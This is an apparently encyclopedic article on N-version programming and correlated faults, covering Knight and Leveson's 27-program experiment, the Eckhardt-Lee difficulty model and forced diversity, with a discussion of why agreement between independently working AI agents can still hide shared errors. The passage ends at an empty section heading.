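# Redundant independent derivation and the correlated-fault problem in N-version programming

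## What N-version programming is, and how it carries over to research

N-version programming is a method for keeping a computer system working despite mistakes in its software. Several people or teams write the same program separately, the system runs all of the programs on the same data, and it acts on the answer that most of them give. N is the number of programs, usually two or three. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1977, and engineers have since used it in airliners, railway signalling and nuclear reactor protection. The case for its very high reliability assumes that people who work separately make mistakes independently, but experiments from 1986 on found that they often do not. The assumption matters again now that anyone can ask several AI agents to work out a research result separately, and may be inclined to believe it if the agents agree.

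### From three circuits to three programs

The idea came from hardware. In triple modular redundancy, engineers install three copies of a component and add a voter, a device that passes on whatever output at least two of the copies produce, so the system keeps working if one copy fails. This works as long as the copies fail independently, which is not guaranteed even for hardware. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

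Software fails because of mistakes in specifying, designing or writing it, not because parts burn out. Three copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so given the same data they produce the same wrong answer, and the voter passes it on. Chen and Avizienis therefore replaced the copies with separately developed programs.

N-version programming starts from one specification, which states what the program must do. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) points out that the specification must also state when the programs' results will be compared and on which data. Separate teams then each write a program without discussing the work with one another. The programs run in parallel on identical inputs, a voter collects their outputs, and the system treats the majority output as correct.

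N-version programming checks the programs' answers only against each other, not against the problem itself. Powell and colleagues contrast it with an older alternative, the recovery block, in which an acceptance test examines the first program's result and a second program runs only if that result fails.

### Faults, failures and coincidence

A version is one of several programs, or derivations, that people or machines produce separately from the same problem statement. A fault is a mistake in a version, and a failure is a wrong output that a fault causes on a particular input. A version with a fault doesn't necessarily fail on every input. For example, if version A of a leap-year routine treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, it has a fault but is still right about 2023 and 2024. It fails on 1900, which is divisible by four but was not a leap year.

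Now suppose that version B looks years up in a table that begins in 1901, and crashes if it receives 1900. Versions A and B have different faults in different parts of the code, and A returns a wrong answer while B returns none, but both fail on the same input. A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not their outputs are identical. If version C is correct, no two versions agree on 1900, so there is no majority.

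Some defenders of the method wanted a narrower definition. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that an N-version system produces a wrong result only when its versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that voting is meant to keep the service running, and that the service stops when most versions fail, however they fail. They added that many of the faults behind the coincident failures in their own programs seemed unrelated, and some were in unrelated parts of the code. Counting identical faults therefore does not show how often versions fail together.

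Two versions fail independently, in the statistical sense, if knowing that one has failed on an input does not change the probability that the other has. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate failure rates. Independent versions still sometimes fail together, but no more often than would be expected by chance.

### The promised gain

Let each of three versions fail on a proportion p of inputs, independently of the others. The majority fails when at least two versions do. There are three ways for exactly two to fail, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way for all three to fail, with probability p³. Together:

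P(majority fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 1%, the result is 0.000298, or about 0.03%. Over a million inputs, a single version would fail about 10,000 times and the voting system about 298 times. With five versions of the same quality, the voting system would fail about 10 times. At p = 50%, the majority fails as often as a single version, and above that it fails more often.

These are large gains from fairly ordinary programs, but they are fragile. If 1,000 of the million inputs make all three versions fail at once, the system fails at least 1,000 times, more than three times the predicted number, however well the versions do on the other inputs.

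The literature doesn't always distinguish between two claims about how independent the versions will be. The original conjecture was that separate programming efforts would greatly reduce the probability of identical faults in two or more versions. Knight and Leveson quote a 1985 restatement by Avizienis that refers to "a low probability" of similar errors, and another from the same year that describes the errors as "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, makes the same distinction. One can expect separate development to make coincident failures rarer without expecting the versions to fail independently. Only the stronger claim justifies the figure of 0.03%. As Knight and Leveson point out, it is also the only one that an experiment can refute, because nobody had said how low a "low probability" was.

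If versions failed independently, voting among them could make the system reliable even if each version was mediocre. Avizienis suggested in 1984 that versions that had not gone through verification and validation might combine into a highly reliable whole at lower cost. According to Knight and Leveson, someone had even proposed buying the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. Knight and Leveson doubted that failures would be independent, because people who solve a hard problem separately tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as the treatment of boundary conditions.

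### What the early systems did when their programs disagreed

The best-known early applications used two programs, so there was no majority to follow when they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. The programs ran on two different microprocessors, and the system continuously compared their outputs. If the difference exceeded a set threshold, the system disconnected itself after a fixed delay. Knight and Leveson explain that this was acceptable because backup procedures allowed the aircraft to keep flying and land safely. Swedish State Railways used two programs for points and signals in the Gothenburg area, and a disagreement between them turned the signals red.

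In both cases the designers treated disagreement as a warning and did not try to work out which program was right. Bishop's arithmetic shows the benefit of this approach. If each version has a 90% chance of being fault-free, three versions have a 97% chance of including a fault-free majority (the expression is the same 3p² − 2p³, where p is now the chance that a version is fault-free). A pair that stops on any disagreement is unsafe only if both versions are faulty, so it has a 99% chance of being safe. The pair is cheaper and safer, but it stops whenever either program fails. Like the voting calculation, this one assumes that the versions' chances of being faulty are independent.

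A railway system can respond to a fault by stopping the train, which is usually safe, but an aircraft in flight needs another system to take over. In the later Airbus A320, which Powell and colleagues describe, each flight control computer runs two programs of different design, one to drive the controls and one to monitor the first. If the two diverge, the computer cuts off its output and another computer takes over. Four such computers, of two types from different manufacturers, serve the pitch axis, so pitch control has four different programs available, plus a limited manual backup.

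Some systems do use voting. At Rome's Termini station, three processing sections with diverse software control rail traffic by majority vote, and a separate hardware device shuts out any section that the system has declared failed. Separate teams wrote the programs in different languages and encoded the data differently.

### The same idea in research

N-version programming has been limited to a few areas of engineering because of its cost. Shape of Code (2026), a software engineering blog, notes that N versions cost around N times as much as one, and that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to begin experimenting with many versions of one specification. It is less clear how much those versions differ. The blog's *Reliability via N-version programming* raises this question for code from different language models, and predicts that the code will show some of the same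 patterns as human-written code.

N-version programming can also be applied to other intellectual products, such as a finding, a proof or a data analysis. In rederivation, separate workers start from the original question and work out the answer again without seeing the first derivation. The workers may be different AI models, one model under different prompts, or several agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) built on the same model. If the answers agree, the result is accepted. The parts correspond roughly as follows.

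| N-version programming | Research |
|---|---|
| Specification | The question as written, with the definitions, data and instructions that every agent receives |
| Version | One derivation: a proof, an analysis or a search of the evidence |
| Input | The case to which the derivation applies, often only the one question |
| Voter | The person or program that decides whether the answers agree |
| Answer key (the reference output for scoring versions) | Often nothing |

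The analogy between N-version programming and research is weakest at the input. A flight control program runs millions of times, so one can measure its failure rate and count how often two programs fail together. A derivation answers a single research question and is either right or wrong, so it has no failure rate. To measure one, we have to treat the agent as the program and a large collection of questions with known answers as its inputs. The resulting rate then has to carry over to a new question, which may be harder than any in the collection.

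Software testing, like research, often lacks an answer key. Some advocates of dual programming proposed running two versions on many cases and counting an output as correct whenever the two agree, which saves the work of finding the right answers. Research by rederivation works the same way. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments scored their programs by agreement, without verifying the outputs on which the versions agreed. Those experiments could not show how often the versions made the same error, because a shared error could have been counted as a correct answer.

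The voter can easily compare outputs that are on/off signals, but Bishop describes how quickly this gets harder. When two trains need the same stretch of track, it is equally correct to stop the first and pass the second or to do the reverse, so two faultless programs can disagree. Voting on each signal separately doesn't help, because the signals have to fit together. Research answers usually differ more than this. Two analyses may estimate slightly different quantities, and two proofs may establish the same theorem under different conditions, so somebody has to decide what counts as the same answer. A strict standard will make sound derivations appear to conflict, while a loose one, such as "the effect is positive", can let wrong derivations agree by chance. If only two answers are possible, any two wrong ones must match.

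A matching answer can also hide a fault. In aircraft software only the output matters, so a fault that never causes a failure does no harm. But a proof with a gap is a bad proof even if the theorem is true, and comparing conclusions will not reveal the gap.

Research is easier in one respect, because the researcher can nearly always stop. When two derivations disagree, the researcher can hold the result back and look for the reason, much as the Gothenburg signals went to red. The researcher doesn't have to let two derivations outvote a third that may be correct. The danger is that the derivations agree on a wrong answer, because then there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

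People met this danger long before there was software. In the early nineteenth century, "computers" were people who calculated mathematical and astronomical tables by hand, and their managers had several of them calculate the same figures separately. *The Calculating Engine*, an 1834 article in the *Edinburgh Review*, calls this the surest check on errors of computation, and surer still if the computers use different methods. (Project Gutenberg lists the article under Charles Babbage, who designed the engine, but according to *Automatic Computation*, a history of the machines, Dionysius Lardner wrote it with Babbage's help.) The article also reports cases where results agreed but were wrong. Some of these came from copying. Thirteen sets of logarithm tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 had the same six errors, which went back to a Dutch work of 1628. But people working separately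 also made the same errors. Prony, who directed the calculation of the great French tables, found on many occasions that three or more computers had returned the same wrong number.

Two people separately computed the position of the star χ Cephei in the Astronomical Society's catalogue and got the same wrong result, identical in every figure. A third, Stratford, checked the catalogue carefully and did not notice the error. A fourth, Baily, suspected an error because of a discrepancy he had observed, but when he recomputed the position he got the same wrong result. He found the mistake only when he went over the calculation again.

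These anecdotes don't show how often such things happen. Estimating that requires many versions, many inputs, a trusted answer key and a statistical test of independence. According to Knight and Leveson, their experiment with 27 programs was the first on N-version programming designed to provide such a test. They asked whether separate production leads to separate errors, a question that anyone who relies on rederivation has to answer.

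## The Knight and Leveson experiment on independent failure

The case for N-version programming conflated independent development with independent failure. A manager can make development independent by keeping the programmers apart, but whether the programs fail independently depends on the finished programs themselves. In a footnote to *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) warn that "independent programming" is not the same as "independent manifestation of errors".

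Engineers can put redundant hardware parts in separate chassis, give them separate power supplies and isolate them electrically, so it is reasonable to assume that the parts wear out independently. But programming errors come from human reasoning, as Butler and Finelli point out, and two people who have never met may reason in the same way.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

John Knight worked at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine. Students in graduate and final-year classes wrote the 27 programs from one specification, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. The task, called the launch interceptor problem, came from an aerospace company. Each program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes and determines whether they come from a threatening object. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits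 inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results as other inputs specify.

The Research Triangle Institute (RTI) in North Carolina had used the same problem in an earlier experiment that produced three versions. RTI had run into ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it based on that experience. An ambiguous sentence could mislead every programmer at once, and the resulting coincident failures would not be evidence of how people err when they think separately.

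The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss their work with one another. They could consult any reference books, since two companies might also use the same textbook. They emailed questions about the specification, and if a question revealed a general flaw in it, every programmer received the answer.

Each student had fifteen sample inputs with correct outputs for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Using the same set for every program would have tended to remove the same faults from all of them, hiding the correlated failures that the experiment was meant to detect.

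Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs. For each input, a version had to produce 241 true-or-false values: a 15 by 15 array, a list of fifteen, and the launch decision. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the output of a 28th program, the "gold program", which served as the answer key. RTI had already run the gold program on several million inputs. The comparison could not detect a fault that the gold program shared with all 27 versions, but any such fault would mean that the true number of coincident failures was higher than the recorded number.

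Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. The researchers estimated that if such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them amount to about twenty years of operation.

### How many coincident failures to expect

The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst was wrong on slightly less than 1%. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed, and on two of those, eight versions failed.

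The number 1,255 means little until one knows how many coincident failures to expect by chance. Let p₁, p₂, …, p₂₇ be the failure rates of the 27 versions. If they fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

To get the probability that only version 1 fails, replace the factor (1 − p₁) in this product by p₁, which is the same as multiplying P₀ by p₁/(1 − p₁). Adding up the 27 ways in which exactly one version can fail gives

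P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

and the probability that two or more fail is what remains:

P(more) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Knight and Leveson published the number of failures of each version, so anyone can calculate how many coincident failures to expect if the versions fail independently. Version 3, for example, failed 2,297 times, so p₃ = 0.002297. Using all 27 rates, P₀ is about 0.981165, P₁ about 0.018708 and P(more) about 0.000127. The expected number of coincident failures in a million inputs is therefore about 127, and the experiment produced almost ten times as many.

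| Versions failing on the same input | Expected number of inputs if failures are independent | Observed number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| One | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | less than 1 | 704 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against independence. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, whereas independent versions with the same failure rates would probably never have done so in the whole experiment. The overall ratio of ten doesn't reflect this, because it counts an input on which eight versions fail the same as one on which two fail.

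To test whether chance could account for the excess, the researchers treated each of the million inputs as a separate trial with probability P(more) of a coincident failure. The number of coincident failures then follows a binomial distribution, with a mean of about 127 and a standard deviation of about 11.3. The test statistic z is the distance between the observed and expected numbers, measured in standard deviations:

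z = (1,255 − 127) / 11.3 ≈ 100

The published test statistic is 100.51. The failure counts give 100.2, and the difference probably comes from rounding. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and about 154 coincident failures would have reached that threshold.

In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, which suggests that the faults did not arise simply from bad habits shared by classmates. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. Version 20 failed on every input that version 8 failed on. If the failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be about 0.3, so the two versions would probably never have failed together.

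### Two mistakes that several programmers made

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them occurred in two or more programs. Some of the faults that occurred in only one program were slips. One programmer forgot to assign a value to a function on one of the paths through it, and another typed y[i] where the program needed y[j]. The faults that Knight and Leveson class as correlated were more obscure, and the researchers describe two of them in detail.

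The first is about comparing angles. Rounding had made correct programs seem to disagree in the RTI experiment, so the students had to compare all real numbers with a supplied function that used only a limited number of digits. Four of the 27 programmers used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. With exact arithmetic this is harmless, because between 0° and 180° the cosine always falls as the angle grows. But near either end it barely changes. The cosines of 179.9° and 180°, for example, are −0.9999985 and −1. If the comparison keeps five decimal places, a program that compares cosines will treat these angles as equal, while a program that compares the angles directly will treat them as different.

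Four people made this same mistake, and it caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions. It accounted for only eight of the 1,255 inputs on which more than one version failed.

In the second example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points between the directions to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0°, or if it is 180° because the chosen point lies between the other two. More than one programmer checked only for 0°. This omission caused one version to fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their algorithms differed. All 37 of those inputs were among the 231. The probability that the two sets would share even one input by chance was less than one in a hundred.

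Knight and Leveson attribute the first mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry, and neither to the specification. They also offer two explanations for the high proportion of shared faults. One is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and in a questionnaire the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had troubled them most. The other is that compilers and testing catch random slips but miss misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, checking each version carefully improves it but raises the proportion of its remaining faults that other versions share. The same could happen to research derivations that have each passed a check for careless errors.

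### Different mistakes, same inputs

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to faults in the code. Some versions failed together because their programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Others had apparently different errors but still failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. The researchers concluded that certain special cases among the inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

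A fault's failure region is the set of inputs on which it makes a program fail. Paul Ammann and Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, mapped slices through the failure regions of faults from the 27 programs. The regions they show varied greatly in size and were solid at the resolution of the maps, meaning that the program gave the wrong output at every point inside the boundary. Two faults cause a coincident failure wherever their regions overlap, which can happen even if the faulty pieces of code do entirely different jobs.

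Suppose one program finds the circle through three points with a formula that divides by the area of their triangle, and another measures an angle with a routine that doesn't handle 180°. The two coding mistakes are unrelated, but three points on a line form a triangle with zero area and may also form an angle of 180°, so one input can make both programs fail.

Bishop describes a further cause, error masking, which needs no difficult inputs at all. Many outputs in the launch interceptor problem are the result of an OR: the output is true if at least one of several conditions is true. If a program gets one condition wrong, the mistake is invisible whenever another condition is true anyway. Let two versions make internal errors independently, at rates a and b, and let q be the probability that all the other conditions are false, so that an error shows. Then:

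- the first version visibly fails at rate aq and the second at rate bq
- if these visible failures were independent, both would fail at rate abq²
- in fact both fail at rate abq, because whatever exposes one error exposes the other

The versions therefore fail together 1/q times as often as expected, or ten times as often when q = 0.1. Bishop estimates that masking could multiply coincident failures in the launch interceptor problem by ten or even a hundred, and suggests that this problem may be something of a worst case.

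This is a serious qualification, more serious than most of the critics' objections to the experiment, because a factor of ten is the size of the overall excess. It can hardly be the full explanation, because versions 8 and 20 failed together about a thousand times as often as chance predicts, and the shared misconceptions are visible in the code. Masking also makes no difference to the users of a voting system, who see only the outputs. But the qualification is a good reason not to apply the figure of ten to other problems.

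### The objections of Avizienis and his former students

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. In their 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson quoted the critics' statements and answered each one. The reply's tone is angry, and Knight and Leveson chose the quotations themselves, but the disagreement was substantive.

Avizienis wrote that the results measured only a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers". At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), he and his colleagues had run an experiment in which students worked in pairs, full time and for pay, over a twelve-week summer. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA programmers were students too, and that they could not see how a salary or a summer would prevent two people from making similar errors. They conceded that professionals might behave differently,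 but not necessarily better, since students' mistakes could well be more random. One participant at Irvine had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, yet this person's faults correlated with those of a Virginia student who had no such experience. Neither this single case nor anything else in the exchange settles what professionals would do.

The critics' most substantial objection was to the experiment's method. Avizienis later described N-version programming as a rigorous process with its own rules for specifications and communication, and he conjectured that this process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as he had published it at the time, and that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with available failure rates. Their average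 version failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they acknowledged that Kelly may have chosen his 100 inputs to be difficult.

Knight and Leveson also argued that the stricter process could work against its own purpose. Their specification was six pages long and contained nothing about algorithms. The specification for the UCLA summer experiment was 64 pages long, prescribed the algorithms for basic operations, and required programs to compare intermediate results at set points. Programs written to such a document have less room to differ. The UCLA team itself reported that the logic of one part was overspecified and that programmers had generally implemented diagrams from top to bottom.

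Later evidence partly supports the critics. Bishop counts eight sets of similar faults in the 27 launch interceptor programs, including one that spanned four versions. A later experiment by Lyu used the stricter process on twelve versions and produced two sets, neither spanning more than two versions. The density of faults also fell, from about three per thousand lines of code to 0.5 after a first round of acceptance tests and 0.05 after a second. One can't attribute the difference to the process alone, because twelve programs offer fewer opportunities for shared faults than 27, and Lyu's tests were much more extensive. Still, better development does seem to reduce the number of shared faults. The remaining failures aren't necessarily independent, though, and Brilliant and colleagues thought that minor changes to the development environment would make little difference to the faults behind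 correlated failures.

Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure was inadequate for such software and had never claimed otherwise. The students had already done their own testing, and the 200 tests only ensured that the programs were fit for the experiment. On whether more testing would have helped, they cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of another program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. This is plausible, because a person who overlooks a special case when writing a program may also overlook it when writing the tests. The UCLA figures also suggest this. There was one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance and one among the five that testing revealed afterwards, though these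 numbers are tiny.

Avizienis and Lyu presented those figures as evidence that identical faults are rare, and therefore as contradicting Knight and Leveson's result. But a count of identical faults does not measure coincident failures, and Knight and Leveson found no sign in the published papers that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for independence.

Kelly and co-authors called it extreme to score the versions by voting on all 241 values as a block, since two versions might then fail on the same input while being wrong about different values. A student at Virginia repeated the voting value by value and got the same results.

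### The NASA experiment with twenty versions

Avizienis had even questioned whether the word "experiment" was appropriate, arguing that nobody could repeat the procedure. By 1990 a team that included Kelly had done something close to that. *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986) describes the planning. NASA, RTI and four universities originally wanted to find out whether a fault-tolerant system is more reliable than a single program that costs the same to develop. That required more programs than the budget allowed, so they settled for producing as many versions of one program as they could and testing whether the faults were independent. They used several universities partly because no single one had enough qualified programmers, and partly because they hoped varied backgrounds would help avoid correlated errors.

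*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan et al., 1991) reports an experiment with twenty versions of an aerospace application that computed an aircraft's acceleration from a set of partly redundant sensors. Sixty programmers developed and certified the versions. Graduate students worked in pairs as paid research assistants in the summer of 1985, under a common protocol for development and communication. According to Knight and Leveson, the versions ran on 921,000 inputs and failed on 0.6% of them on average, and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

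This answers several objections, because the programmers were in paid teams, the method was closely related to the one at UCLA, and one of the critics took part. It also partly answers the point about masking, since Bishop notes that the sensor program is mostly arithmetic and gives an OR little opportunity to mask errors.

The NASA result is also harder to interpret because some of the dependence between versions may have come from the specification that all the teams received. Bishop reports that the versions contained many nearly identical faults, largely caused by misunderstandings of the specification or of the problem. The teams had asked an average of 150 questions each about the specification. The launch interceptor specification, by contrast, had already been through a round of correction.

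Two of the NASA faults were dissimilar but often caused failures on the same inputs. Both were in the code that detects broken sensors so that later steps can leave them out. A version that makes a mistake there uses too many sensors or too few, most likely just when a sensor breaks. The two programs therefore failed in bursts at the same moments.

### What Knight and Leveson did not claim

In their 1986 paper, Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independent errors does not hold for this particular problem. They wrote that the result might or might not extend to other programs. They said that a system may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, but not that N-version programming fails to work or that nobody should use it. They thought that using more versions might make up the difference. Their programs were small, from a few hundred lines to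 about a thousand, so they could not contain the faults that arise at the interfaces between parts of a large system.

Knight and Leveson's one piece of practical advice was to put off using N-version programming in systems where failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence. As they quote it in their 1990 reply, the advice applies to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence. By then they held that N-version programming would not be their first choice for improving safety, and that nobody should rely on it for extremely high reliability. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic.

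More experiments of this kind could not have settled the argument in the method's favour. Butler and Finelli show why nobody could establish independence for the systems that matter most, although Kelly claimed in 1989 that it can hold if developers follow best practice. Suppose three versions each fail about once in 10,000 hours. If they are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If the true figure is ten times in 100 million hours, they are not independent, but the system would have to run for more than a thousand years to give a reasonable chance of seeing even one coincident failure. A year-long test that found none could not distinguish between the two cases.

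## Why hard inputs make separate versions fail together

Knight and Leveson suggested that separate versions fail together partly because some parts of a problem are harder than others. A year before their paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had modeled this possibility in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In their model, versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though nobody communicates or copies.

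### The difficulty function

The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a version fails on input x when it is drawn at random from all those a development process could produce from the same specification. If θ(x) = 0.2, one team in five gets x wrong on average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that difficulty depends on the process as well as the input, so teams with other tools or training may have a different θ.

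The random elements in the model are which of the many possible programs a team writes and which of the many possible inputs the system receives in use. Nothing else is random, because a finished program either always fails on a given input or never does.

Let E stand for the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. A randomly drawn version then fails on a random input with probability E[θ]. Now suppose two teams each write a version. On a particular input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), and the fate of one has no bearing on the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

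P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability of joint failure if the versions failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than independent versions would, even though the teams worked in perfect isolation.

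Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that are tossed together under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other, so each lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. They actually do so in 26%, the average of 0.16 and 0.36, because both coins are always under the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

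Eckhardt and Lee show that versions which rarely fail are not necessarily close to independent. If most inputs never cause a failure and a few often do, the average failure rate is low, but the versions' failures cannot be independent.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the result in terms of evidence. If one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. His example is an aircraft landing in severe wind shear, which is harder to program for than straight and level flight in good weather. Dividing the formula for P(both fail) by E[θ] gives the size of the effect:

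P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

The same reasoning applies to hardware, for which Hughes published a similar model in 1987. If one of two identical pumps in an emergency cooling system fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for all pumps of that type.

### When a majority vote stops helping

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. A single version fails on

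0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

or 5.9% of inputs. When it fails, the chance that the input was a hard one is 0.05/0.059, or about 85%. A second version therefore fails on about 43% of the inputs that defeat the first.

Now let three versions vote. On any particular input they fail independently, so the formula for a failed majority, 3p² − 2p³, applies with θ(x) in place of p. The majority fails on about 0.03% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones:

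0.9 × 0.000298 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.050

Voting reduces the failure rate from 5.9% to 5.0%, whereas putting the 5.9% average straight into the formula gives 1.0%. The vote removes nearly all the failures on easy inputs, but those were only a small part of the total.

The result depends heavily on how hard the hard inputs are:

| θ on the hard 10% of inputs | One version fails | Majority of three fails | Majority of very many fails | Majority of three, if independent |
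|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.9% | 3.5% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.9% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 2.2% |

At θ = 0.8, voting makes the system slightly worse, and adding versions makes it worse still.

The reason comes from the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that jurors choose between two verdicts, and that each juror is right with the same probability, independently of the others. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right rises toward one if that probability is above one half and falls toward zero if it is below.

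In Eckhardt and Lee's model, each input in effect has its own jury, whose members are right with probability 1 − θ(x). As versions are added, the vote converges on the right answer only where θ(x) is below one half. Where θ(x) is exactly one half the vote remains a coin toss, and where θ(x) is higher the majority almost always fails. The failure rate of the whole system therefore approaches

P(θ > ½) + ½ P(θ = ½)

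So it isn't enough for versions to be right more than half the time on average. In the last row of the table, they are right 91% of the time, but a large majority of them still fail on each hard input.

Condorcet's jurors had only two verdicts to choose from, but programs and researchers can be wrong in many different ways. If the wrong answers are scattered, a rule that picks the most common answer can still find the right one even where θ(x) is above one half. Eckhardt and Lee count an input as a failure whenever most versions fail on it, even if their wrong answers differ, which is too pessimistic for a system that can use such a rule.

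Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting cannot do worse on average than a single program if θ never exceeds one half. They also constructed a case in which the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises again with more. They thought it perhaps highly unlikely that voting would do worse in practice, and the 1986 experiment gives this view some support. At most eight of the 27 versions failed on any one input, which suggests that θ was no more than about 0.3 on the inputs tested.

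But versions can fail together far more often than independent ones would, even when no input is very hard. In the example that Eckhardt and Lee considered reasonable for real software, θ is never above 0.1 and a single version fails on about 0.02% of inputs. Five versions fail about a hundred times less often than one, while five independent versions would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, when five independent ones would be enough. Eckhardt and Lee made up the values of θ because nobody had measured any.

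### Forcing the versions to differ

So far all the versions have come from one process, with one difficulty function. A manager could instead require the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, in the hope that they find different inputs hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to cover this forced diversity.

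Let θA(x) be the probability that a version made by method A fails on x, and θB(x) the same for method B. Both versions fail on x with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over the inputs, and using the definition of covariance, gives

P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. If those inputs tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

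For example, suppose two kinds of input are equally common. Method A fails on 1% of the first kind and 9% of the second, while method B fails on 9% of the first and 1% of the second. Each method fails on 5% of inputs overall, so if failures were independent, any two versions would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. Two versions made by method A actually fail together on 0.41%, the average of 0.01% and 0.81%. A version made by A and one made by B fail together on only 0.09%, because 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009 for either kind of input.

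Finding methods with opposite weaknesses is much harder than writing them down. Littlewood and Miller estimated a positive correlation between two difficulty functions from the programs of the 1986 experiment. They obtained a negative correlation from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call this case rather contrived. In their view, nobody could yet justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

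Forced diversity can still help when the covariance is positive. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, θAθB is never more than the average of θA² and θB². A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If all-A and all-B pairs fail together equally often, a mixed pair does so no more often than either, and usually less often.

If two development methods aren't equally good, using one version from each may be worse than using two versions made by the better method, because the weaker method's errors may outweigh the benefit of variety. But two mediocre methods with different weaknesses may make a better pair than the two best methods. Choosing between these options requires detailed knowledge of where each method goes wrong, which managers seldom have.

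The argument above applies to systems that fail only when every version fails. Under majority voting, using different methods can reduce failures, but it can also spread them to more kinds of input. Suppose that a system sometimes receives three rare kinds of input. Method A always fails on kinds 1 and 2, B on kinds 2 and 3, and C on kinds 1 and 3. If all three versions use method A, the majority is wrong on two kinds of input. If each version uses a different method, the majority is wrong on all three kinds, because two of the three versions fail on each. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best way to mix methods in a vote of three.

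### Measured difficulty functions

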